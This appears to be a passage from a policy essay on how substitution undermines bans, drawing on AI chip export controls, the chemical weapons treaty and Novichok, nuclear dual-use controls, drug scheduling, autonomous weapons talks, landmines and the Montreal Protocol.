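A Chinese company can also use American technology without importing it, by buying chips through a subsidiary in another country, renting chips in a foreign data centre, or paying for access to an American AI model. American rules treat these methods differently.

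The 2022 rule mainly covered chips going to China, so Chinese companies could still buy them for use elsewhere. The October 2023 rule restricted sales based on where the buyer had its headquarters. Rhodium Group concluded that all Chinese entities and their subsidiaries were now barred from buying the A800 and H800 chips.

Renting chips is harder to control because they never change hands. A data-centre company in Malaysia or Singapore can buy them lawfully and sell computing time to a Chinese customer, who sends in data and receives a trained model. American export law covers transfers of goods, software and technology, and the Commerce Department has generally not treated renting out computing power as an export. In May 2025 the department warned that a provider may still need a licence if it knows that a Chinese customer will train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence,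 but the warning does not cover commercial training.

President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, and therefore how many their data centres could rent out. The Trump administration scrapped it in May 2025. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would give the Commerce Department power over remote access to restricted chips. Chatham House recommends checking cloud customers' identities in addition to limits on hardware.

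Access to finished models is even more open. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) discusses a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military. The sales were legal because export law did not restrict sales of AI services to such subsidiaries.

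The government briefly tried to control models directly. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its most capable models to comply with a Commerce Department order, and restored it on 1 July after the department lifted the restrictions. Since then companies have again decided for themselves whom to serve. Google, for example, allows services in Hong Kong, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict them.

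The Atlantic Council compares this with the spyware trade, in which sellers set up subsidiaries abroad when their home countries tightened the rules. It recommends regulating the whole network of subsidiaries, resellers and investors. A Commerce Department rule of September 2025 partly did this by extending restrictions on listed companies to firms at least half owned by them. The department suspended the rule for a year that November, during a trade truce with China.

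A Chinese company that opens an office in Singapore may simply want customers there. To tell whether it is avoiding export limits, an outsider would need to know who owns the office and what it does with the computing power.

### Did the controls still cost China capacity?

The A800 and H800 support the view that sellers defeated the rule by designing chips just below its limits. For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy chips that did nearly everything the restricted ones did. Tightening the rule stopped new sales, but Chinese companies kept the chips Nvidia had already delivered.

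The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 shows how long that stock remained useful. DeepSeek published the model in December 2024, more than a year after the ban on H800 sales, and reported training it on 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this came to $5.6 million. That figure understates the cost of developing the model because it covers only the final training, not earlier research and experiments.

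Chatham House treats DeepSeek as evidence that better methods can make up for restricted hardware, and attributes its progress to memory management and synthetic data rather than to the most advanced chips. DeepSeek's engineers used computing power very efficiently. But V3 was trained on H800s, which were H100s with slower links, so it is weak evidence that a developer can manage without advanced chips and better evidence that the 2022 rule had withheld little.

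The same DeepSeek report also shows that the slower links reduced performance. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to move data between chips, and noted that this limited the speed of calculation. They would have needed some of those units for communication on H100s too, so the restriction explains only part of the loss.

The 2023 rule would have hindered DeepSeek much more. If training time depended only on processing power, the same run on 2,048 H20s would have taken more than a year instead of two months. DeepSeek could have bought more chips, but it would have needed more money, electricity and networking. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the success of American policy, though blaming chip shortages could also help excuse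 any lag behind American rivals.

Even Chatham House, which is critical of the controls, accepts evidence that they limit the computing resources of Chinese companies. Whether this counts as success depends on the aim. Goodman and colleagues argued in 1995 that the United States also gains when a potential adversary has to spend more money, effort and time to acquire technology. The controls met that modest standard while the H20 was the best chip Nvidia could legally sell to China. They would not have met the stricter aim of preventing anyone in China from training a powerful model, because a company with enough H20s and time could still train one.

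The quality of Chinese models does not show how much computing power the chip controls have denied Chinese developers either. A strong model might reflect chips bought before a ban, chips rented abroad, better methods or training on another model's output. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, some observers suspected that it had trained the model on the output of American ones. The US Treasury secretary then announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property, according to the Atlantic Council. To measure the effect of the controls, an analyst would need to compare each developer's computing power, which developers seldom publish, with the amount it would have bought without the controls, which nobody can observe.

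## Replacing a listed item with an unlisted one

Nvidia got around the 2022 chip rule by reducing only the speed of a chip's links. When a ban lists specific items, a buyer can instead switch to one that isn't listed. The drafters can add that item, but first they have to learn that it exists and agree that it is dangerous, and by then the buyer may have switched to another.

Lists remain popular because they are easy to apply. A customs officer can check a shipment against a list without knowing what the buyer intends, and a company can find out in advance whether it needs a licence. A purpose test also covers unlisted substitutes, but officials then have to judge what an item is for. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses both a list and a purpose test.

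### What counts as a chemical weapon

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, defines chemical weapons without naming any chemicals. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack. This rule is called the general purpose criterion.

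Chlorine is a common example, because industry uses it in large amounts. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it in war, in a terrorist attack or in any other deliberate attempt to hurt or kill. The drafters defined chemical weapons by purpose so that the rule would also cover poisons nobody had yet developed.

The second half of the definition makes intent easier to judge. A permitted purpose protects the owner of a toxic chemical only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A laboratory that says it is testing gas masks can justify a small sample, but not several tonnes. Inspectors can measure a quantity even when they can't tell what its owner is planning.

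The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or as ingredients for them. The chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3 have considerable peaceful uses, and those in Schedule 3 are common in commerce. The schedules determine what members must declare to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, and how closely its inspectors check. According to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

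A state that develops an unlisted poison as a weapon breaks the treaty just as it would with a listed one, but it avoids having to report the chemical and undergo the inspections that follow.

### Novichok

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War in a programme called Foliant. Its later work could have aimed to produce weapons that the coming Chemical Weapons Convention would not list, which writers often describe as the programme's purpose. The earliest work can't have had that aim, because the lists did not yet exist. Former Soviet scientists say the work began in the 1970s, and governments negotiated most of the convention in the 1980s. Russia denies that it ever researched or produced the agents.

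There is better evidence for another cause of the gap, secrecy. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, write that Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but did not try to add them to the schedules because they feared exposing intelligence sources and telling other countries about a new class of weapon. A public list of dangerous items is also a guide to them, so the people who keep it may leave out some of the items that worry them most.

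On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent who had defected to Britain, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. In June a woman in nearby Amesbury sprayed her wrists with a Novichok from a discarded perfume bottle and died nine days later.

Britain told the OPCW it was highly likely that Russia had either ordered the attack or lost control of its own materials. It also accused Russia of failing for many years to declare its chemical weapons programmes. Russia called the accusations unfounded. The agent was not on any schedule, but this made no difference to Britain's case, because the treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical to kill people. Britain and its allies expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions.

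The attack was an open violation and too serious to count as a slice. If there was any salami-slicing, it happened earlier, while chemists were developing unlisted agents. A government could have described much of that work as research on protection, and it had no duty to report the work.

### Adding Novichok to the schedules

Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in October 2018. Russia made a competing proposal a month later and formally objected to the first one in April 2019. In September it dropped the most disputed part of its own text. OPCW members adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, the first time they had changed the schedules. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

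Since then, members have had to report any site that holds or makes the listed agents, even for medicine or protection, and to declare each year what they plan to do there. Inspectors visit these sites. The exemption for laboratories that make only small amounts for research or medicine depends on a laboratory's total for the year, so splitting the work into small batches doesn't help a laboratory qualify. The OPCW's staff explained the new duties in *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020).

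The delay may have kept some information from being declared, because members don't have to declare facilities they have already dismantled. In April 2018, a month after the Salisbury attack, Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say the agents were first made. Russia said it was doing this because it had finished destroying its declared stockpile. But as Costanzi and Koblentz point out, Russia would not have to declare the centre under the new rules if the buildings were gone by June 2020.

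Two of the new entries cover whole families of chemicals. Kelle (2022) estimates in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that these families include about 300 billion possible molecules. Some critics objected that many of these might be fairly harmless, while others thought that two families were too few. In August 2020, the same summer that the changes took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok agent that was still not on any schedule. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete.

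The general purpose criterion made poisoning Navalny illegal, but it did not make the violation any easier to respond to, and the members did little to enforce the ban. Russia suggested a visit by OPCW experts, which never took place. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members sent Russia formal questions, and Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not address them. The next month 55 members repeated the request. Members had the right to demand an inspection on Russian territory, but none had done so when Kelle wrote. He doubted that an inspection would produce conclusive proof and was certain that it would divide the members further.

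### From whole plants to parts

Nuclear suppliers had a list before they had anything like a general purpose criterion for exports. The NPT, which took effect in 1970, requires international inspection when members export equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or processing nuclear material (treaty text in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). A committee of exporters turned that phrase into a list. After India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974 using foreign technology, a second body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), agreed on its own list. Members called it a trigger list because exporting anything on it triggered a demand for inspections. Neither list covered dual-use goods, which are ordinary industrial products that also have a nuclear use.

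In the 1950s and 1960s a government could buy a complete nuclear plant. France, for example, supplied Israel with a reactor and a plutonium separation plant. By the 1980s, according to *Preventing Illegal Exports* (Albright 2001), states that wanted nuclear weapons had little success buying complete plants, so they looked for parts, drawings and materials instead.

Pakistan replaced a listed item with unlisted ones in the 1970s. In March 1977 France told Pakistan that it was cancelling the sale of a plant for extracting plutonium. By then Pakistan had begun buying equipment for uranium enrichment, a different route to the bomb. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, uses British archives to show that Pakistan bought mainly dual-use goods, which suppliers could usually export without restriction.

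As early as 1976, Britain knew that Pakistan might be buying inverters for enrichment. These devices control the speed of electric motors and have many ordinary uses, such as in lifts. The NSG was the natural place to agree on a response, but it held no full meetings between September 1977 and March 1991. Several members wanted to supply only countries that opened all their nuclear sites to inspection, but France had refused. The United States had also turned its attention to plutonium. Britain therefore put inverters under export control on its own in 1978, then asked other manufacturing countries one by one to do the same.

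British officials had doubts about the control from the start. A summary of one government file, in NonProArchive's *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023), records that the buyer already had similar inverters and engineers trained to use them. An ordinary electronics firm could make more, or the buyer could build them from components. Britain had restricted one product and could expect the buyer to switch to another. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978, the year the control began.

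Iraq similarly sought centrifuge parts, machine tools and raw materials from European companies in the 1980s. The NSG's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* describes a state that acquired unlisted dual-use items and used them to build items on the trigger list. It doesn't name the state, but the description fits Iraq.

Unlike Pakistan, Iraq had joined the NPT, so its weapons programme violated the treaty whatever equipment it used. The gap was in the rules for suppliers, which let a company legally sell the programme an unlisted machine.

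### Dual-use lists and catch-all controls

The discovery of Iraq's programme after the 1991 Gulf War brought the suppliers back together. In April 1992 they agreed to control dual-use exports, and a British minister told Parliament that 27 countries had taken part (Hansard, 1992). The new list had 67 categories (NTI, *Nuclear Suppliers Group*) and came into force on 1 January 1993 (VERTIC, *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*).

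About 16 years had passed since Britain noticed the inverters. The official who led the drafting later said that suppliers had known about the dual-use problem before the war, and that the war gave them the political support to agree quickly. They then needed only four working meetings over nine months. Most of the delay therefore came from disagreement among governments, and very little from the difficulty of writing a list.

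A list of 67 categories still leaves out most industrial goods. Some governments therefore added catch-all controls, which require a licence for any item, listed or not, if it is going to a forbidden use. In 1992 the United States applied such a rule to certain missile projects in several places, including Pakistan, according to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Implementing Appropriate Export Controls on Nuclear Related Items and Technologies* reports that by 2021 many supplier countries combined lists with catch-all controls.

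A catch-all control depends on what an item will be used for, which moves much of the work from the customs officer to the seller. Exporters have to know their customers and watch for warning signs, which a busy sales office may miss or choose to ignore. After Pakistan's nuclear test in 1998, the United States made the task easier by naming particular Pakistani organisations on its Entity List, since an exporter can check a name much more easily than a purpose. But a list of names has the same weakness as a list of goods, because a buyer can set up a company that is not on it.

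Stewart argues in a separate study that the reforms after Iraq were an improvement, but too limited to deal with the wider risks of nuclear-related trade.

### New drugs

Unlike the weapons cases, drug law provides some figures on how much a broader rule helps, because chemists produce new drugs that imitate banned ones while staying outside the wording of the law. Governments have tried listing these drugs one at a time, banning whole chemical classes, and banning anything with a certain effect. Britain took the last approach in 2016, when it banned the sale of any psychoactive substance that the law did not exempt.

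*Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (Rock, Treble and Copeland, 2026) examined drug-related deaths in England, Wales and Northern Ireland from 2007 to 2022. Many of the new drugs came from China, which controlled some synthetic cannabinoids individually in 2015 and 2018, then banned many families of them in May 2021. The table totals the study's figures for how often laboratories found these drugs in people who had died, except for a few that the laboratories could not identify.

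| Year China controlled the drug | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 20 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 2018 | 54 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 2021 | 5 | 50 | 81 | 100 | 10 |
| Not controlled by 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Detections of the drugs that China listed in 2018 fell from 54 to 5 the next year, while detections of drugs that China had not yet controlled rose from 5 to 50, so one group almost exactly replaced the other. After the class-wide ban of 2021, detections of the newly banned drugs fell from 100 to 10, and no similar rise in substitutes followed. Two new drugs outside the Chinese definition appeared, but laboratories found them only three times in 2022.

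These results are promising for class-wide bans, but they cover only one full year after the ban. Rock and colleagues ran no statistical tests because British, Chinese and UN controls came too close together to separate their effects. They found that declines followed Chinese laws more closely than British ones, even though Britain had usually acted first and its 2016 law was broader. The breadth of a ban may matter less than where a government can enforce it.

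The evidence on opioids is less encouraging. The United States put all fentanyl-related substances under temporary control in 2018, and China banned the class in May 2019. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* reports that American police and customs officers then encountered fewer fentanyl variants that were not individually listed, though GAO did not determine why. But in 2019 a drug from another family of strong opioids, the nitazenes, began to appear widely in Europe and North America, according to *Nitazenes* (2025). *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)* (2026) says researchers have linked the American and Chinese bans to the spread of highly toxic opioids outside the fentanyl class. The British data include no nitazene detections in 2020, 26 in 2021 and 18 in 2022.

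The timing fits displacement but does not prove it, since sellers might have taken up nitazenes anyway. The substitutes were also a small part of the market. New opioids made up 1 per cent of the opioids found in British deaths from 2013 to 2022. In the United States, courts sentenced 3,639 people for trafficking ordinary fentanyl in the 2024 fiscal year and 348 for trafficking its variants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)*.

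Germany had a similar experience on a smaller scale. It passed a class-wide law in 2016 and extended it in 2019, and chemists then produced variants just outside its definitions, according to *Identification of the synthetic cannabinoid‐type new psychoactive substance, CH‐PIACA, in seized material* (2022). The paper also reports that Europe was recording fewer new drugs each year, probably mainly because of changes in the law. Class-wide bans seem to make substitution harder without ending it, and they can push sellers towards drugs that are less familiar and more dangerous.

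### What purpose tests cost

The main difficulty with a purpose test is proof. American drug law already had a flexible rule for "analogues", unlisted drugs that closely resemble listed ones. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports that the Justice Department finds these cases burdensome because prosecutors have to argue about the structure and effects of each new drug. Some drugs also don't qualify as analogues because their effects are unpredictable. Partly because a list is easier to use in court, some policymakers wanted to list fentanyl variants formally, and Congress made the class-wide control permanent in July 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

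Britain's 2016 law has a similar problem. One of the new drugs found in 2022 fell outside it because nobody had yet shown that the drug was psychoactive.

Intent is even harder to prove than an effect, because the evidence is often in somebody's plans. Kelle asks how enforcers of the chemical weapons treaty can know what a chemical is for. Many officials would struggle even to tell whether a chemical is on a schedule, since that can require a chemist. An AI ban defined by purpose would raise the same question about a developer's plans.

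Purpose tests and other broad rules can also catch lawful work. In 1979, a British official described the dilemma over dual-use exports. The government could treat every export "as if they were intended for a sensitive use", which would seriously penalise British companies, or it could accept any reasonable explanation and risk being deceived. Drug researchers have faced a lighter burden. American officials approved all 28 scientists who applied to study fentanyl-related substances after 2018, but researchers complained about how long approval took. Civil rights groups warned GAO that courts might convict people over substances that turn out to be harmless.

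The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces these problems by using its lists mainly for declarations and inspections. Inspectors can ask about a scheduled chemical without first proving what a government intends to do with it. A member that hides a stock of a Schedule 1 chemical, other than a small laboratory amount, has broken its duty to declare it, whatever it planned to do with it. If a chemical is unlisted, the other members have to show that its owner meant to use it as a weapon, and they may not be able to do that until someone has been poisoned.

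## How substitution keeps a ban from gathering enough members

The makers of new drugs look for substitutes once a ban is in force. Substitutes can also weaken a ban earlier, while governments are still deciding whether to join. A government that joins gains mainly from the other members' restraint. If those members can reach the same end by permitted means, their restraint is worth less, and the ban may never attract enough members to work.

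### The smallest group that gains

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) builds a general model of choices between two options, such as joining a treaty or staying out. It starts from a 1969 Newsweek story about why professional ice hockey players still didn't wear helmets after one of them suffered a serious head injury. One player said that this was foolish, but that he went without a helmet because the others did. He said nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one.

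In the version of the model that best fits a ban, every state is better off the more the others hold back, but each does better by not holding back itself. The key number, k, is the size of the smallest group whose members gain from restraint even if nobody else joins. States outside that group do even better by free-riding.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 states are considering a ban on a weapon. Each member loses 6 by holding back, and its restraint is worth 1 to every state, including itself. Each member of a group of m therefore gains a net m − 6. Six members only break even, so k is 7.

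Suppose that members can replace the weapon with a permitted technology that is half as dangerous to the others. Each member's restraint is then worth only 0.5. Twelve members only break even, so k rises to 13. If the substitute removes 70 per cent of the benefit of restraint, each member's restraint is worth 0.3, and all 20 states together only break even.

These figures leave the cost of joining at 6, which is realistic only if the substitute costs its owner about as much as it is worth. A cheap, effective substitute would also lower the cost of joining. In general, k is the smallest whole number above c/b, where c is the cost of joining and b is the value of one member's restraint. A substitute raises k only if it reduces b by a larger proportion than it reduces c.

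| Effect of the substitute | Cost to each member (c) | Value of one member's restraint (b) | k | Gain to each state if all 20 join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute | 6 | 1 | 7 | 14 |
| Removes half the benefit | 6 | 0.5 | 13 | 4 |
| Removes 70% of the benefit | 6 | 0.3 | none | 0 |
| Removes 70% of the benefit and 80% of the cost | 1.2 | 0.3 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Removes 70% of the benefit and nearly all the cost | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 5.8 |

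With the cost at 1.2, the ban needs only five members to be worthwhile, fewer than before the substitute existed, but it brings each state about a third of what the original ban would have. With the cost at 0.2, every state gains by joining even if no other state does. All 20 would sign without pressure, but the ban would remove only 30 per cent of the danger it was meant to remove.

Schelling assumes that all states are alike, so only the number of members matters. He also points out that the number of non-members can matter more. If enough ships hunt whales without limit, no group of whalers can gain by holding back, however large it is. The same may be true of a weapon that one major power could use against everyone else.

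### Treaties that ask for little

Governments comply with most treaties, and some scholars concluded in the 1990s that international rules seldom need enforcement. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) objected that governments choose which treaties to write, so they may comply because the treaties require little of them. Downs and his coauthors compared this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before, perhaps because it has switched to easier pieces.

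Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it, and they argue that deeper treaties need stronger punishments. In their model of a trade deal, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A threat to suspend the deal for two periods can hold them to a 5 per cent cut. Even a threat to suspend it for ever can hold them to a cut of only about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal.

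SALT II, the 1979 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, is one of their examples of shallow cooperation. It cut the number of missile launchers and bombers but let land-based missiles with several warheads increase by 40 per cent by 1985. With the cruise missiles permitted on bombers included, the treaty allowed 50 to 70 per cent more nuclear weapons. Both sides could give up launchers because they could put more warheads on the ones they kept.

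Nobody can observe what governments would have done without a treaty, and Downs and colleagues admit that their ways of estimating it are crude. Still, their argument is a reason not to judge a ban by its membership, because drafters who ban a technology that members already know how to replace can expect many signatures and few violations.

*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes a similar trade-off in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. After the United States announced that it would not ratify, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for the carbon that their land and forests absorb. They joined, but the treaty then required smaller cuts. Barrett argues that a treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require substantial change, and that trying to fix one of these usually makes the others harder to achieve.

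### When joining becomes the better choice

Once a ban has k members, it is worthwhile for them, but they can still gain by leaving. In the original example, a member that leaves saves 6 and loses 1, whatever the size of the group. Schelling also considers cases in which staying out becomes less attractive as the group grows. In these cases, the ban sustains itself once its membership passes a critical mass, which is larger than k.

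A trade penalty can create a tipping point, above which the remaining states want to join. Suppose that each member gives every state a benefit of 1 and that membership costs a state 6. Each member also refuses some trade with outsiders, which costs every outsider 0.5 and, for simplicity, costs the members nothing. If nine states have joined, an outsider gets 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 and would get 10 − 6 = 4 as a member, so it stays out. If 11 have joined, an outsider gets 11 − 5.5 = 5.5 and would get 12 − 6 = 6 as a member, so it joins. The founders therefore have to recruit 11 states by other means, and the rest should then follow.

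A substitute that halves the value of restraint raises the number of members needed only from 11 to 12, because the penalty provides most of the incentive to join. Ways around the penalty do much more damage. If outsiders can replace half of the trade they lose, no number of members is enough, even when restraint keeps its original value.

Governments also join bans because they care what others think of them. According to political scientists who study international norms, or shared standards of proper behaviour, campaigners first persuade some governments to adopt a new norm. Once enough have adopted it to reach a tipping point, others follow quickly, partly to conform, in what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called a norm cascade. Eventually people stop debating the norm. Women's suffrage is a standard example. Twenty states adopted it between 1848, when the campaign began, and 1930, and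 about 48 more did so in the next 20 years.

In past cases, the tipping point rarely came before about a third of all states had adopted the norm, though the theory doesn't explain why. Some states matter more than others, especially those whose absence would defeat the norm's purpose. A norm spreads more easily when governments agree on what counts as a violation, and they may struggle to agree when the forbidden practice differs only slightly from accepted ones.

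### Autonomous weapons at the UN

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone activates it. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Remote-controlled drones are not autonomous if an operator selects the targets and decides to attack them, and some autonomous weapons don't use AI.

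Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2016 they created a group of experts, which agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019 but no binding rules. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

Supporters of a treaty did better in the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority but can't bind states on such a matter. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. In October 2026, 163 states in one of its committees backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to a Red Cross statement reported in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

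The convention's members met for a review conference on 16 November 2026. By then, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding one. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported that, according to diplomats, some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

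The members argued through the night over a few words and reached a compromise early on 21 November. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

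### How weapons became more autonomous

Armed forces had been adding autonomy to their weapons for decades before the talks began. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles without an order for each shot, because a crew may have only seconds to react. Loitering munitions circle over an area until they find a target, then dive into it. One of the earliest, Israel's Harpy, detects radar signals and attacks their source. In Ukraine, some drones can follow a target that an operator has chosen and complete the attack even if jamming cuts the radio link.

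Each of these was a modest change with a plausible military reason. The ship's gun mainly shoots at missiles, the Harpy attacks radars, and a person still picks the drone's target. This was mostly closer to drift than to salami-slicing a rule the developers had accepted, because no treaty banned such weapons. Unlike drift, it began before there was a ban to erode.

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), argue that practice of this kind sets a norm before diplomats write one. They studied air defence systems, whose operators usually approve an attack or have the power to stop it. In a crisis, they may have too little time and too little understanding of the system to question its recommendations. By accepting this as normal, armed forces have lowered the standard of human control without public debate. A treaty that requires human control could then end up approving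 the limited role operators already have.

If a treaty banned only weapons that attack without human approval, a member could easily substitute a nearly identical weapon that has an operator press a button to approve the attack. The substitute would be almost as fast, so other states would gain little from the member's restraint.

Members would also find it hard to tell who was complying with the ban. Schelling notes that when people carry concealed weapons, nobody knows how many others are armed, or therefore whether it is wise to go unarmed. Anews reports that public information about recent conflicts often does not show how far a person was involved in a particular attack. An inspector who examined the weapon might not be able to tell either, if a software change could remove the operator from the decision.

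Campaigners have responded by asking for a narrower ban. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The Red Cross has a similar position. Such a treaty would probably let members keep most of their defences against missiles, so states would give up less by joining.

### Opposition from the major powers

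A simpler explanation for the lack of a treaty is that powerful states don't want one. The United States, Russia and Israel make advanced weapons, and they openly opposed the proposal. Under the consensus rule, any one of them could have blocked it, whatever the other members thought about substitutes.

The votes fit this explanation better. If substitution were making a ban less attractive to everyone, support should have fallen as weapons became more autonomous, but it has stayed high since 2023. Supporters also make up far more than a third of all states, so the norm may lack the particular states that matter most. But the votes are weak evidence of commitment, because a government can support a resolution without giving up any weapons.

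The two explanations are also connected, because a government that already has such weapons would lose more by joining. But governments that use them don't always oppose a ban. Ukraine relies heavily on drones, and LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists it among the states that supported a binding protocol or were open to one.

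Open opposition therefore explains the result in Geneva better than substitution does. Substitution may matter more if the supporters go ahead without the major powers, because they would then have to decide whether restraint among the remaining members was worth what they would give up. Some observers and former military officials already want governments to prepare for talks outside the convention, according to InfoCom.

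### Landmines

In 1996 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened its rules on landmines but did not ban them, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. By May 1997 about 60 states supported the ban, roughly a third of the world's states. France and Britain, which both produced mines, backed the treaty in mid-1997, and more than 120 states signed it that December. The norm against the mines spread even though the United States, Russia and China did not join.

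Permitted alternatives helped governments accept the ban on anti-personnel mines. The treaty covers mines set off by the "presence, proximity or contact of a person", so soldiers may still detonate explosive charges by remote control and lay mines against vehicles. These weapons replaced part of the military value of anti-personnel mines but brought back less of the danger to civilians, much of which came from mines that stayed active long after a war. In the model, the substitutes reduced what governments gave up by joining more than they reduced the value of restraint.

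The alternatives to anti-personnel mines later seemed inadequate to some members of the Mine Ban Treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine, which was already at war with Russia, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text doesn't provide for suspension.

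The five governments that withdrew feared a neighbour that had never joined the treaty, so the restraint of more than 150 other members was little help to them. No one had weakened the treaty through small evasions before they left. The five are a small share of the membership, but they include some of the members with the strongest military reasons to want mines. A norm can spread without a major power's support and still fail to hold the states that feel most threatened by that power.

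### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. These include chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Only 46 countries ratified the treaty at first, but they included all the major producers, and every country had joined by 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*.

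Substitutes made this much easier. Refrigerators can run on other chemicals, so members could stop using CFCs without giving up refrigeration. Unlike a disguised autonomous weapon, a good substitute for CFCs does not bring back the harm the ban is meant to prevent. According to Barrett, the companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty opened a new market for them as it closed the old one.

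Members also agreed not to trade with outsiders in CFCs or products containing them. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how the market open to outsiders shrank as more countries joined, until staying out made little sense. According to Barrett, members never had to impose the restrictions. The threat was credible because blocking these imports would also have stopped production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Poorer countries had a further reason to join, since richer members paid their compliance costs through a fund that had received $2.27 billion by July 2007.

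Some substitutes caused problems of their own. HCFCs also damage the ozone layer, and in 2007 the members agreed to phase them out faster. HFCs don't damage the ozone layer but contribute strongly to global warming, so the members dealt with them in a later amendment, agreed in Kigali. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* says this amendment also has a trade measure, designed to draw in more countries once enough have joined.

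Scholars disagree about how much the Montreal Protocol itself achieved. Downs and colleagues call it shallow, because most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before governments ratified it. They quote a 1994 paper in which Barrett doubted that the treaty had done much better than no treaty. In 2008 Barrett gave it far more credit and wrote that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight.

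The judgements apply to different stages of the treaty. The original text required only partial cuts in CFCs, but by 1998 the members had adjusted or amended it seven times and were phasing the chemicals out. Cheap early limits helped the treaty gain members, and the trade restrictions gave them a reason to stay as it became stricter. A shallow ban can therefore be a useful start if its members can tighten it later, as this treaty's members did when HCFCs and HFCs turned out to be harmful.

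## Which parts of a ban on AI development could be replaced piece by piece

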